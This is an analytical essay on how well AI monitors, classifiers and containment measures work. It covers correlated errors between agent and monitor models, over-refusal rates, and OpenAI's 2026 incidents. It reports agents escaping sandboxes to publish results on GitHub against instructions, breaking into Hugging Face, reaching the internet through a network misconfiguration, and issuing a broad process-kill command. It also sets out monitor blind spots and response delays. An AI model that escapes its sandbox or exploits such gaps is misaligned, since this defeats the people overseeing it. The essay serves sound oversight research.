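Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A similarity of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model gives each possible answer.

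If an agent and a monitor each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. The monitor is then wrong on 55% of the questions the agent gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated.

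Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models used to judge other models' answers favoured those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, assessed 38 models on about 8,700 questions each. In another experiment, stronger models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two had different knowledge.

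This weakens a popular plan for supervising AI, in which one capable model checks another. As both models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones the supervisor would make too.

The result doesn't show how often a monitor would miss real misconduct. The experiments used questions with known answers, and strong models will seem to make the same mistakes wherever the answer key is wrong. A monitor can also have evidence that the agent lacks, and recognising that an agent has broken into a server is often easier than breaking in. The models Gemma judged were from 2024 or earlier. Even so, a developer should not assume that a second language model reading the same text is an independent layer. A probe of activations or a fixed rule about network traffic is more likely to fail independently.

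### What classifiers stop and what they refuse by mistake

A classifier should be judged by how many harmless requests it refuses as well as how many dangerous ones it catches, because one that blocked every request would never miss a dangerous one. Anthropic published figures for both in early 2025. It trained classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, then tested a model with and without the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24% more computation.

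Anthropic described a version that uses less compute in January 2026. It screens all traffic with lightweight detectors, including activation probes, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a newsletter, discusses this work alongside a Google DeepMind study of probes for offensive cybersecurity, a harder subject. Known attack prompts still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method in that study. Both companies designed their systems to stop misuse by people, so the results don't show whether the systems would catch a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

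On a service with 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means about 50,000 refusals. If 1,000 of the day's requests were dangerous, and the classifier caught 95% of them while wrongly refusing 0.05% of the rest, only about one refusal in 54 would be correct. Most users would never notice, because the wrong refusals fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden category, such as virologists and security engineers. OpenAI gives some of these people separate access. According to 日本時事新聞, its Daybreak programme offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted defenders, and Rosalind does something similar for the life sciences.

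### OpenAI's replay of earlier misbehaviour

Published evidence about monitors for agents is less detailed. OpenAI's July post concerns an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. During limited use by staff, the model did things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, staff told it to post the results of a programming contest only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public website for code, and after an hour the model found a gap in its sandbox and published them there. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

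OpenAI suspended access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it so the user can decide whether the work may continue. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

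That is encouraging but hard to weigh, since OpenAI did not say how many cases it replayed or what share were detected. It acknowledged that a replayed model may not repeat its original misbehaviour, because its answers vary and its original environment is recreated imperfectly. A rerun in which nothing goes wrong is therefore weak evidence that the monitor would have caught the original action. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay could not show how well they work against new ones.

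The label "low severity" can also understate an action's risk. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to shut down on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the damage was trivial, but a slightly different delay could have made it more serious.

OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The first version of the safeguards had been deliberately cautious, and the company was adjusting them to interrupt people less often. It did not publish the false alarm rate.

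Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the suspension but warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The warning applies most strongly to the new tests, which cover failures that have already happened. It applies less to the power to pause a session, because a monitor that checks whether a model is breaking a user's restriction may detect a breach even if the model uses a method nobody has seen before. OpenAI had found the original failures the same way, by giving a few people access, watching what happened and being ready to stop.

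A lack of serious alerts can also be misleading. In March 2026, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. No real session had triggered the highest alert. About 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff who were deliberately testing the system. These figures could mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed problems. Before the summer, OpenAI also did not monitor all of the research runs in which models used tools, so good results from staff use could not show whether the unmonitored runs were safe.

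### The rules OpenAI adopted after the summer

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring and set time limits for responding to alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring of every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

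Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an immediate halt, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording.

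This rule suits an unpredictable system because being unable to explain what the model is doing is enough reason for staff to stop it. But the two half-hours could add up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. At the pace of the July attack, roughly five actions a minute, agents could take about 300 actions in that time.

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The work did not stop for two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule called for a pause roughly two hours sooner. The human response was slow, although the agent had only limited access to the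 internet.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers of the network. In November it published a fuller set of rules. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. This removes the human delay for one clearly defined kind of breach, but a person still has to decide whether to pause the work in less clear-cut cases.

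OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can end a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works on the machines that run the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If the central system fails, the frontier models' output also stops.

At five actions a minute, agents take about three actions in 35 seconds and about 750 in two and a half hours. Eliminating the 35-second delay, as OpenAI is trying to do, would therefore prevent about three actions, while a faster decision could prevent hundreds.

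OpenAI also changes the balance between the layers as a model passes its staged reviews. Isolation and monitoring matter most during research, because OpenAI does not think developers can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. At that stage, the models have not finished their safety training, and research can involve larger groups of agents than any product, such as the 10,000 OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Once staff use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on training, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts.

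EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. Monitoring is also getting harder, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, people who were apparently OpenAI staff warned that if the trend continues, they would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with their current systems. Activation probes may fill some of the gap, since they don't rely on written reasoning.

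### Safeguards that are switched off

These calculations apply only to safeguards that are running. On 29 September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies often have not been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He called this a possible factor in the recent incidents but did not name a particular case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

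OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged leaving safeguards off in the tests that went wrong. Anthropic had also run its models without the monitoring it uses on public versions, and OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. A developer who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model has a good reason to turn off its refusals, since a model that declines every task reveals little about its abilities. That reason doesn't extend to monitors and barriers, which matter more in such a test than in ordinary use because the refusals are gone.

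Chan was speaking before 18 November, when OpenAI published rules under which it monitors every internal use that involves tools. The rules apply only to OpenAI, which wrote them and can change them. The same day, EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had allegedly escaped from test environments. The state is seeking a court order that would make safeguards compulsory.

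Outsiders have also begun to examine the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could produce the numbers missing from the July replay by planting known cases of misconduct among ordinary work, then counting how many led to a stop, how long each stop took and how often the same case got past several layers.
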